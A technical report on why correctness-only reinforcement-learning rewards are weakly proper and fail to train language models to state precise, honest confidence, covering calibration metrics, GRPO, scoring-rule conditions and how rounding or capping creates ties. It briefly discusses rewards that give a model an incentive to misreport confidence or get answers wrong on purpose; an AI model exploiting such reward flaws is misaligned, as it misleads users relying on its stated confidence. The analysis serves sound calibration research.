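# Weakly proper rewards and why they fail to train precise honest reporting in AI

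## How a language model states its confidence and how training scores it

A language model can answer a question and also state how likely the answer is to be correct. Developers who train the model with rewards can base the reward partly on this stated confidence or ignore it. A reward is *weakly proper* when no statement earns more on average than the honest one, but some other statements earn just as much. The usual reward for training models to reason has this property because it gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states.

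Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model writes "Canberra" and adds "90% confident". During training, a grading program compares "Canberra" with the reference answer, finds a match and awards one point. The stated confidence doesn't affect the score. "Canberra" would also have earned one point at 50% or 99%, and "Sydney" would have earned nothing at any percentage.

The confidence a model states can matter a good deal to the user. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The cause may be appendicitis or a kidney stone, and a clinician who is unsure might order a blood count and a urine test. Whether to wait for the results could depend on whether the model puts appendicitis at 95% or 70%.

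*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a quiz devised by Kalai and colleagues in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A user who acts on an answer with a 95% chance of being right then gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, while one who acts on an answer with a 70% chance loses 2. The user therefore needs a confidence figure that is honest, meaning that it matches the real chance of being right, and also precise, because "more likely than not" is true of both answers and doesn't help the user decide which to act on.

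### Confidence in words and confidence in token probabilities

A language model states its confidence in tokens (the word fragments that make up its output), such as "Confidence: 80%". Ordinary training does not explicitly teach it to do this, as *ConfTuner* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) called confidence stated this way "verbalized probability" and showed that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, could learn to give it in digits or in words such as "medium".

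The probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer is different from the confidence it states. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can obtain it without asking the model. But as Lin and colleagues explain, it measures uncertainty about wording. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the claim itself is not in doubt.

Stated confidence and token-probability confidence can differ widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token-probability confidence on the same items. The size of this gap depends on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them when measuring their token probabilities. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question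 and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence also varies with the form of the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers to trivia questions, the models gave 0.114 more confidence to the dataset's main form of the answer than to another accepted form. Stated confidence can still add information to token probabilities. In the four models studied in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it helped predict when a model would abstain even after controlling for the model's token probabilities.

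From here on, this report discusses stated confidence, which is what the user sees. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a single response is enough to obtain it, even from a model whose internals are hidden.

### Honest uncertainty about a settled answer

Let *c* be the model's stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and let *p* be the success probability, the actual chance that the answer is correct given the information the model has. The honest report is *c* = *p*.

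A model can reasonably be less than certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia, even though it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges in a footnote that once the model has written its answer, the grade can no longer vary, so in that sense the probability that the answer is correct is 0 or 1. A predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which.

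For example, their training data used questions that require two particular paragraphs of evidence, set among irrelevant ones. They removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs equally often. Removing a paragraph doesn't change a question's correct answer, but it does change how often a model with that much evidence gets such questions right, and *p* refers to that frequency.

Nobody can observe *p* for a single answer, since grading shows only whether it is right or wrong. Estimating *p* requires pooling answers that seem alike, and the estimate depends on which answers are pooled. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem as the target confidence for every problem of that type. They acknowledged that this might give "10 × 10 = 100" a low target because GPT-3 did badly on two-digit multiplication in general.

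### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% are correct. Calibration does not guarantee good *discrimination*, which is how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers use several measures of these properties. To illustrate them, suppose a model states 0.9 for five answers, four of them correct, and 0.6 for another five, two of them correct.

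Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. It measures the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Here the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between *c* and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. At 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten scores add up to 2.25, so their average is 0.225.

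AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The six correct and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Confidence assigned at random would average 0.5.

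The measures can disagree. In the table below the ten answers stay the same and only the stated numbers change.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A model that writes 0.6 every time has a perfect ECE on these questions but doesn't help the user choose which answers to trust. AUROC detects this problem, but it depends only on the order of the numbers, so it is the same for the overconfident reports in the top row and the calibrated ones beneath them. The Brier score is sensitive to both faults, but the score alone doesn't show which one is present. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE, partly because ECE compares confidence with accuracy and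 so shifts whenever accuracy does. Real evaluations also need far more than ten answers, because with five in a bin, a different result on one answer moves that bin's accuracy by 20 points.

### How reinforcement learning changes what the model writes

Reinforcement learning uses the fact that a model can give different responses to the same question. The model is called a *policy*. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*). The digits of a confidence report are also tokens, so the policy has some probability of writing 90 after "Canberra" and some probability of writing 70, and training can change both.

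*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. Fixed rules scored each response. In mathematics, the score depended on whether the final answer matched the known result, and in programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Responses that put the reasoning between the required tags earned a further reward of equal weight.

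The next step compares each response with the others to the same question. The result is the response's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 12 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 follow the format. The format reward raises every score equally, so subtracting the average cancels it. The correctness rewards have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives each correct response an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable. The model then responds to new questions and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 of these cycles. If all 16 responses to a question earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the comparison provides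 no signal for updating the model.

The rule behind the update is the *policy gradient*. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive it in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* from the aim of raising the average reward:

gradient of average reward = average over responses of [reward × sum over tokens of the gradient of log(probability of the token)]

The inner gradient is the direction to adjust the model's parameters to make a token more likely, and the reward scales that adjustment. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response, such as the model's typical reward on that question, removes a lot of noise without changing the average adjustment. The average stays the same because token probabilities always sum to 1, so adjustments that give every sampled token equal weight cancel out on average.

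This way of computing advantages is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. It also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and, in its original form, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes GRPO as widely used, but details vary between studies. Damani and colleagues, for example, sampled 32 responses per question, dropped the drift penalty and did not divide by the standard deviation.

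Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a response that ends "90% confident" has an advantage of +0.58, then the reasoning, the answer "Canberra" and the "90" all get +0.58, regardless of what each contributed to the result.

### The correctness-only reward and the reward pair

The *correctness-only reward* is computed by a program that extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The program may require an exact string match or, for mathematics, use a checker that recognises equivalent expressions. The rest of the response does not affect this score. Developers can add a format reward that requires a confidence figure, but that reward is the same whatever the figure is.

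Studies that reward only correctness differ in whether the model states a confidence during training. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, it does, but the reward ignores it. Damani and colleagues trained their correctness-only model to write only reasoning and an answer. For the evaluation, they appended a sentence to its output to elicit a confidence between 0 and 100. Any overconfidence in a model trained this way cannot come from updates to its confidence digits, because it wrote none in training.

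To compare rewards one needs a common notation, and Tan and colleagues supply one. A reward pair (*f*, *g*) consists of the reward f(c) for a correct answer and the reward g(c) for a wrong one, each as a function of the stated confidence. A model whose answer has success probability *p* and which states *c* then earns on average

p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c).

If the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, then f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.21 on average and stating 0.95 earns about −0.27, so exaggerating lowers the average reward. If the reward depends only on correctness, then f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0, and the average reward is *p*. The model then earns 0.7 on average whether it states 0.7, 0.95 or 0.1.

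## How to test whether a reward is strictly proper, weakly proper or improper

To classify a reward, we compute the average, or expected, reward E(c, p) = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c) and find the value of *c* that maximizes it for each *p* between 0 and 1. If c = p is always the only maximum, the reward is strictly proper. If c = p is always a maximum but sometimes ties with other reports, the reward is weakly proper. If some other report has a higher expected reward than c = p for even one value of *p*, the reward is improper.

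The formal definitions come from statistics. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who reports the probability distribution P when the outcome follows Q. They call a scoring rule *proper* if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, and *strictly proper* if equality holds only when P = Q. For an answer that is either right or wrong, Q reduces to *p* and P to *c*, and the inequality becomes E(p, p) ≥ E(c, p).

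Under these definitions a strictly proper rule is also proper, so a rule described only as "proper" may or may not let other reports tie with the honest one. *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2012) and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) use the words in the same way. But *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) uses plain "proper" for rules that make honesty the only best report. *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) does too, and calls a rule "weakly proper" if honesty is a best report but need not be the only one. Anyone who reads that a reward is "proper" therefore has to check whether the paper defines the term with a strict or a weak inequality.

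The test assumes that *p* stays the same whatever the model reports, but a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, when readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. They prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations of this kind in which the highest-scoring prediction is inaccurate, even though an accurate one exists. A confidence figure written after the answer can't change whether the answer is right. But the model also chooses the answer, which gives it some control over *p*, so a reward for both accuracy and confidence needs a separate check that accounts for this control.

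The test also ranks reports by average reward alone. Carvalho points out that this assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, which is often unrealistic for people. The assumption suits reinforcement learning better, because the plain policy gradient raises the average reward.

### Four rewards at a success probability of 0.7

The table shows what a model with a 70% chance of being right earns on average if it understates its confidence, reports it honestly or exaggerates it.

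| Reward | f(c), if correct | g(c), if wrong | State 0.5 | State 0.7 | State 0.99 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | weakly proper |
| Correctness plus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.406 | strictly proper |
| Negative absolute error | −(1 − c) | −c | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.304 | improper |
| Right side of 0.5 | 1 if c > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 if c < 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | weakly proper |

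In the last row, a report of exactly 0.5 earns half a point either way.

The second reward adds the reversed Brier score to the point for correctness, as Damani and colleagues proposed. A model that states 0.99 earns 0.9999 when it is right and −0.9801 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.7 × 0.9999 − 0.3 × 0.9801, or about 0.406. The honest report of 0.7 averages 0.49. For any *p*, the average is 2pc − c², or p² − (c − p)², which is highest at c = p and falls on either side.

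Negative absolute error resembles the Brier score, since it also penalises the distance between the report and the outcome. But without the squares, the average reward at *p* = 0.7 is −0.7 + 0.4*c*, a straight line that rises until *c* = 1. Adding 0.01 to the stated confidence gains 0.01 in the 70% of cases where the answer is right and loses 0.01 in the other 30%, so a higher report always earns more on average. For any *p* above 0.5 the best report is 1, and for any *p* below 0.5 it is 0. A reward of *c* for a correct answer and −*c* for a wrong one is improper for the same reason, because its average differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on *c*. Gneiting and Raftery show that a similar reward, the "linear score", is also improper, though they call it intuitively appealing. It equals the probability density the forecaster placed on the value that occurred.

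The last reward gives a point for a report above 0.5 on a correct answer or below 0.5 on a wrong one. At p = 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected reward, and a report of 0.3 has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery give this rule, the zero-one score, as an example of one that is proper but not strictly proper.

If a table for one value of *p* shows another report beating the honest one, the reward is improper. If another report ties with the honest one, the reward is not strictly proper. But one table can't show that a reward is proper, because the result may differ at other values of *p*. At p = 0.5, for example, the negative absolute error averages −0.5 whatever the model states, so checking only that value would make this improper reward look weakly proper. A short program can compute E for every whole percentage of *c* and *p* and list the best reports for each *p*. It is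 worth running this check on the reward code itself, which may round or cap numbers in ways that the written formula doesn't show.

### Deriving the slope condition

For rewards that change smoothly with *c*, calculus covers every *p* at once. Tan and colleagues give the derivation for pairs in which *f* and *g* have continuous slopes, f′(c) and g′(c). With *p* fixed, the slope of the expected reward is

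dE/dc = p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c).

If the honest report is a best report, E has a peak at c = p, and a smooth curve is level at its peak. So p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, and this has to hold for every *p* between 0 and 1. Moving the second term to the other side and dividing by p(p − 1) gives f′(p)/(p − 1) = g′(p)/p. Since the equation holds at every value, *c* can replace *p*:

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c).

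Here *h* is a name for the common value of the two ratios. It follows that f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c h(c). Substituting these into the slope of E gives

dE/dc = p(c − 1)h(c) + (1 − p)c h(c) = (c − p)h(c).

If *h* is negative everywhere, the reward is strictly proper. When the report c is below *p*, the factor c − p is also negative, so the slope is positive and a higher report earns more. When c is above *p*, the slope is negative and a higher report earns less. The expected reward therefore peaks only at c = p. Where *h* is zero, the slope is zero whatever *p* is, so the expected reward is flat. If *h* is positive at some value, the reward is improper, because a model whose *p* equals that value would earn more by moving its report slightly in either direction.

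The test for a smooth pair starts by comparing f′(c)/(c − 1) with g′(c)/c. If they differ at any *c*, the reward is improper. If they agree everywhere, the next step is to check the sign of *h*.

For the Brier score, f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c, so the ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c both equal −2. For the correctness-only reward, both slopes are zero, so *h* is zero for every c. Tan and colleagues conclude that this reward satisfies their weak definition but not the strict one. For the negative absolute error, the ratios are 1/(c − 1) and −1/c, which are equal only at c = 0.5. Similarly, *p* = 0.5 was the only probability at which no other report had a higher expected reward than the honest one.

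The formulas for f′ and g′ also provide a quick way to reject a reward. When *h* is zero or negative, *f* never falls and *g* never rises as *c* increases. A reward is therefore improper if it ever falls with higher confidence in a correct answer or rises with higher confidence in a wrong one. A reward can pass this check and still be improper, as the negative absolute error does.

A developer can also use the condition to design a reward, by choosing *f* and solving for *g*. If the reward for a correct answer is *c*, then f′(c) = 1 and h(c) = −1/(1 − c), so g′(c) = −c/(1 − c). Integrating gives g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), plus any constant. Tan and colleagues call this pair the Brier-log hybrid. It gives a correct answer the same score as the improper reward of *c* and −*c*, but a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence gets about −3.6 instead of −0.99.

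### Isolated zeros and flat regions

A reward can be strictly proper even if *h* is zero at a few separate points. A model that states some *c* above its success probability *p* loses, on average,

E(p, p) − E(c, p) = ∫ from p to c of (x − p)(−h(x)) dx.

If h is zero at only a single point, the zero doesn't reduce the loss, because the loss is an area and a point has no width. Take h(c) = −(c − 0.5)², which is zero only at 0.5. A model with p = 0.5 that states 0.7 loses 0.0004 in expected reward, compared with 0.04 under the Brier score. The reward with this h is still strictly proper, but the penalty near 0.5 is so small that it might barely affect training.

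If *h* is zero across a whole interval, the area between any two reports in that interval is also zero. A model whose *p* lies in the interval can therefore report any value in it without lowering its expected reward.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) uses a form of this condition that also covers rewards with sudden steps. As Gneiting and Raftery state Schervish's theorem, under some technical conditions on continuity, a proper reward corresponds to a weight spread over the values between 0 and 1, and the reward is strictly proper if and only if every open interval between 0 and 1 carries some weight. For a smooth reward, the weight at each point c is −h(c). A step puts a lump of weight on a single value.

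Suppose a user will act on an answer only if the chance that it is right exceeds some cut-off, which depends on how bad it is to act on a wrong answer compared with ignoring a right one. The weight at a value measures how much the reward counts decisions with that value as the cut-off. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, the reward for being on the right side of 0.5 gives weight only to a cut-off of 0.5, and the correctness-only reward gives weight to none.

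For a reward with a step at cut-off *t*, a model with p = t should earn the same on either side. If *f* rises by A at the step and *g* falls by B, that requires tA = (1 − t)B, or

A/B = (1 − t)/t.

Kalai and colleagues' quiz meets this requirement because its gain of 1 and loss of t/(1 − t) are in that ratio.

A developer can easily make a threshold reward improper by moving the cut-off without changing the points. Suppose a developer wants the model to be careful about claiming high confidence, and gives one point for a report above 0.8 when the answer is correct or below 0.8 when it is wrong. A model with p = 0.7 that honestly reports 0.7 earns the point only when its answer is wrong, so it averages 0.3. If it reports 0.9, it averages 0.7. The reward is improper because equal points for right and wrong answers work only with a cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.8, a wrong answer reported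 above the cut-off must lose four times as many points as a correct one gains.

### Classifying common rewards

| Reward | f(c) | g(c) | h(c) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | weakly proper |
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −2 | strictly proper |
| Correctness plus k × Brier | 1 − k(1 − c)² | −kc² | −2k | strictly proper |
| Logarithmic | ln c | ln(1 − c) | −1/(c(1 − c)) | strictly proper |
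| Correctness plus k × logarithmic | 1 + k ln c | k ln(1 − c) | −k/(c(1 − c)) | strictly proper |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | −1/(1 − c) | strictly proper |
| Spherical | c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) | (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²) | −1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2) | strictly proper |
| Right side of 0.5 | 1 above 0.5, 0 below | 0 above 0.5, 1 below | 0 except for a step at 0.5 | weakly proper |
| Confidence won or lost | c | −c | ratios differ | improper |
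| Negative absolute error | −(1 − c) | −c | ratios differ | improper |

In the table, *k* is a positive number that sets the weight of the confidence part.

Tan and colleagues call a reward "non-hackable" if it is proper and never gives a model an incentive to get answers wrong on purpose. The plain Brier score and the plain logarithmic score fail the second requirement, so their summary table marks both "No", even though both are strictly proper as tests of honesty about a given answer.

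The same paper includes a family of strictly proper rewards that approach the correctness-only reward as a setting increases. A reward can therefore be strictly proper even though a dishonest report lowers its expected value only slightly.

When a developer adds two rewards together, their *h* functions add too. A correctness-only reward has an *h* of zero, so adding it neither creates nor removes a flat region. A strictly proper reward stays strictly proper after adding a weakly proper reward, or a format reward that is the same for every confidence figure. Multiplying *f* and *g* by the same positive number doesn't change the type of reward, but multiplying only one of them makes the ratios unequal. A developer who doubles the confidence penalty for wrong answers to discourage overconfidence therefore ends up with an improper reward. For example, with f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −2c², a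 model with p = 0.7 does best by stating about 0.54.

Rescaling a proper score by a quantity that depends on the outcomes can also make it improper. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite a 1973 result by Murphy that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

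### Where the condition comes from

Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived the slope condition in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), for scoring tests on which students give probabilities for the possible answers. They wanted a scoring system under which a student, whatever his level of knowledge, gets the highest expected score if and only if he reports his real degrees of belief. They called this the "reproducing property" and showed that the slope condition is necessary and sufficient for it when a question has two possible answers. The second part of their paper covers questions for which students supply the answers themselves, as a language model does. A small modification of the scoring system is enough for these questions, and Tan and colleagues describe it as a constant extra reward when the correct answer is among those supplied.

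Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities expressed the condition in terms of a curve. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general idea back further, to a characterisation by McCarthy in 1956 for any finite set of outcomes. Let G(p) = E(p, p), the average reward for honesty at each *p*. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the rigorous version by Gneiting and Raftery is that a reward is proper if and only if

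f(c) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c) and g(c) = G(c) − cG′(c)

for some convex curve G, meaning one that never bends downwards. It is strictly proper if and only if the curve is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. At a kink, where the slope G′ is not unique, any slope between those on the two sides will do.

This is easier to see on a graph with *p* on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical. If a model always states the same *c*, its average reward follows a straight line from g(c) at p = 0 to f(c) at p = 1. If the reward is proper, the line for each *c* touches the curve G at p = c and never rises above it. For correctness plus Brier, G(p) = p², and each report gives a different tangent. For correctness-only, G(p) = p, so G is a straight line and every report gives that same line. For the reward for being on the right side of 0.5, G is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5,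 and all reports above 0.5 share its right arm.

A reward can be improper even if G is strictly convex. The negative absolute error is an example, with G(p) = 2p² − 2p. At p = 0.7, the line for c = 0.7 has a slope of 0.4 and the curve has a slope of 0.8, so the line crosses the curve instead of being tangent to it. Lines for higher reports therefore pass above the curve at p = 0.7.

The curve, the weights and *h* contain the same information, because G″(c) = −h(c) wherever G is smooth. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof of Schervish's result under somewhat restrictive assumptions and connects it to the version based on convex curves.

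### How rounding, capping and binarising create ties

A strictly proper reward can lose its strictness in the code that processes the model's stated confidence. It matters whether precision is limited in what the model can write or in what the grader scores.

Limiting the model to whole percentages changes little if the grader scores the number as written. Tan and colleagues prove that under a proper reward, at least one of the allowed values just below and just above *p* is a best report. If *h* is negative throughout, no other allowed value is as good. Their experiments used whole numbers from 0 to 100 and converted each number *n* to (n + 0.5)/101, so that a report of 100 counted as about 0.995 rather than as full certainty.

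If the grader rounds the reported number before scoring it, all reports that round to the same value earn the same reward. Suppose the grader rounds to the nearest tenth and applies correctness plus Brier. A model with p = 0.7 then earns 0.49 on average whether it states 0.66, 0.70 or 0.74. This reward is weakly proper because it still trains the model to choose the right tenth, but is flat around each tenth.

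Rounding the reported probability can make a reward improper rather than weakly proper. With the Brier score, the model should switch from one tenth to the next exactly halfway between them, which is also where the rounding switches. With the logarithmic score, the model should switch at a different point. For example, a model with *p* = 0.852 averages about −0.431 if it reports honestly and the grader rounds its report to 0.9. If it states 0.84, which the grader rounds to 0.8, it averages about −0.428. The honest report is therefore not the best one in a narrow range of *p*, from 0.85 to about 0.855.

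Capping reported confidence gives all reports beyond the cap the same reward. The logarithmic score needs some cap, because a wrong answer at full confidence would otherwise score minus infinity. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting the values to between 1/203 and 202/203, so ties occur only among reports below about 0.5% or among those above about 99.5%. A lower cap does more harm. If the grader treats every report above 0.9 as 0.9 and applies correctness plus Brier, a model with p = 0.97 averages 0.936 whether it states 0.9, 0.97 or 1. The model then has no reason to report different confidence for answers that are right 90% of the time and answers that are almost always right.

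Binarising the report is the most extreme change. If the grader converts every figure above 0.5 to 1 and every figure below it to 0, the reversed Brier score becomes 0 when the report is on the right side and −1 when it is on the wrong side. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 then earn the same reward for a given outcome. Apart from a constant, this is the threshold reward in the last row of the first table.

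Some training code accepts only a pass or a fail, so the developer has to binarise the score. If the model passes whenever its squared error is below 0.25, the reward depends only on whether the stated probability is on the right side of 0.5, which makes it weakly proper. A stricter limit makes it improper. With a limit of 0.09, a correct answer passes only if the model states more than 0.7, and a wrong answer passes only if it states less than 0.3. A model with p = 0.6 never passes if it reports honestly, but passes 60% of the time if it states 0.8.

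A random pass mark avoids this. The grader passes the response with probability 1 − (1 − c)² when the answer is correct and 1 − c² when it is wrong. Each reward is still 0 or 1, but the average is one minus the expected Brier score. At p = 0.7, a response stating 0.5 passes 75% of the time, one stating 0.7 passes 79% and one stating 0.99 passes about 71%. This makes the reward strictly proper again but adds noise to each training step.

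## What gradient training does to a report that the reward ignores

Under the correctness-only reward, a model receives the same average reward whatever confidence it states. Policy-gradient training adjusts the model to raise its average reward, and changing the stated confidence can't raise it. The updates that come from the stated confidence itself therefore don't make it more or less accurate on average. The stated confidence can still change during training, sometimes a lot, because training also changes how the model reasons and because practical training methods differ from the plain policy gradient.

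### Why the average update is zero

Suppose the model writes its confidence last. Let *z* stand for everything it writes up to and including the answer, and let π(c | z) be the probability that it then writes the figure *c*. The whole response has probability π(z) × π(c | z), and the logarithm of this product is log π(z) + log π(c | z). The policy gradient therefore splits into two parts:

gradient of average reward = average of [r(z) ∇ log π(z)] + average of [r(z) ∇ log π(c | z)]

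Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The reward r(z) depends on *z* but not on *c*, because the grader reads only the answer. The second part contains the updates that come from the confidence figure. To find its average for a given *z*, we weight each figure the model could write by its probability and add up the results:

Σ π(c | z) r(z) ∇ log π(c | z) = r(z) Σ ∇π(c | z) = r(z) ∇ Σ π(c | z) = r(z) ∇1 = 0

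The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 for all parameter values. Under a reward such as correctness plus Brier, *r* would differ from one figure to the next, so we could not move it outside the sum, and the total would generally not be zero.

Suppose that after "Canberra" a model writes 90 with probability 0.75 and 70 with probability 0.25. The model computes a score for each figure, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. Because the reward ignores the figure, the response has the same advantage *A* whichever one the model writes. Before scaling by the learning rate, the update raises the logit of the written figure by *A* times one minus that figure's probability, and lowers the other logit by the same amount. The logit of 90 therefore rises by 0.25*A* when the model writes 90 and falls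 by 0.75*A* when it writes 70. But the model writes 90 three times as often, so the average change is 0.75 × 0.25*A* − 0.25 × 0.75*A* = 0. This holds whether *A* is positive or negative, and whether the right confidence in the answer is 90% or 10%.

The result also holds for GRPO, which computes advantages by comparing the correctness of the answers in a group. Once the answers are fixed, each confidence figure's contribution still averages to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this. Dividing by the length of the response, as in the version of GRPO in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, can make a small difference if some reports take more tokens than others, because the update's weight then depends slightly on the report.

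*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that nothing in the objective lowers the confidence a model reports for a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, nothing raises its reported confidence when that is too low for a correct answer. The correctness-only reward has no overconfidence bias in Tan and colleagues' sense, because it penalizes neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. They still place it at the overconfident end of a spectrum, because the strictly proper rewards that approach it penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence.

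The zero-gradient result is proven and applies directly to stated confidence, as does the result about KL penalties at the end of this section. The evidence for the other effects is less direct because the experiments below measured accuracy, styles of reasoning, translation quality or the spread of a model's output probabilities, rather than stated confidence.

### Confidence that comes along with better reasoning

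The first part of the gradient, which changes the reasoning and the answer, is usually nonzero. If different ways of reasoning tend to lead to different confidence figures, training that favours one way of reasoning also changes how often the model writes each figure.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A model has two approaches to a set of questions.

| | Share of responses | Correct | Stated confidence |
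|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Approach B | 40% | 30% | 60% |

The average reward is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. On average, a response that uses A earns 0.16 more than this and one that uses B earns 0.24 less, so training makes A more common. If training continues until the model uses only A, the model still writes 90% after A, as it did before training, but its reports as a whole have changed because those that followed B no longer appear.

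| | Before training | After, same questions | After, questions where A is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 70% | 54% |
| Mean stated confidence | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| Gap | 24 points | 20 points | 36 points |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the training questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks slightly, and the Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.25. But the model now writes 90% every time, so its confidence no longer helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The last column assumes that the model does the same on questions that both approaches get right 54% of the time. Switching to A doesn't improve accuracy on those questions, and the gap grows from 24 points to 36.

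Selection can also lower confidence. If A ended with a stated confidence of 60% and B with 90%, the same training would lower mean confidence from 72% to 60% while accuracy rose to 70%. For a small update that multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its advantage, mean confidence changes by roughly the step size times the covariance between advantage and stated confidence. Within a question, this covariance is positive when correct responses tend to have higher stated confidence than wrong ones, so a reward that ignores confidence will tend to make such a model more confident.

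There is good evidence that training selects among ways of reasoning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that writes Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training with a reward for correct answers, the share with code rose to around 90% within 15 steps, then fell as the model's reasoning in plain language became more accurate. The related model Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with code (39.9%) than without (61.5%), and most of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to plain language.

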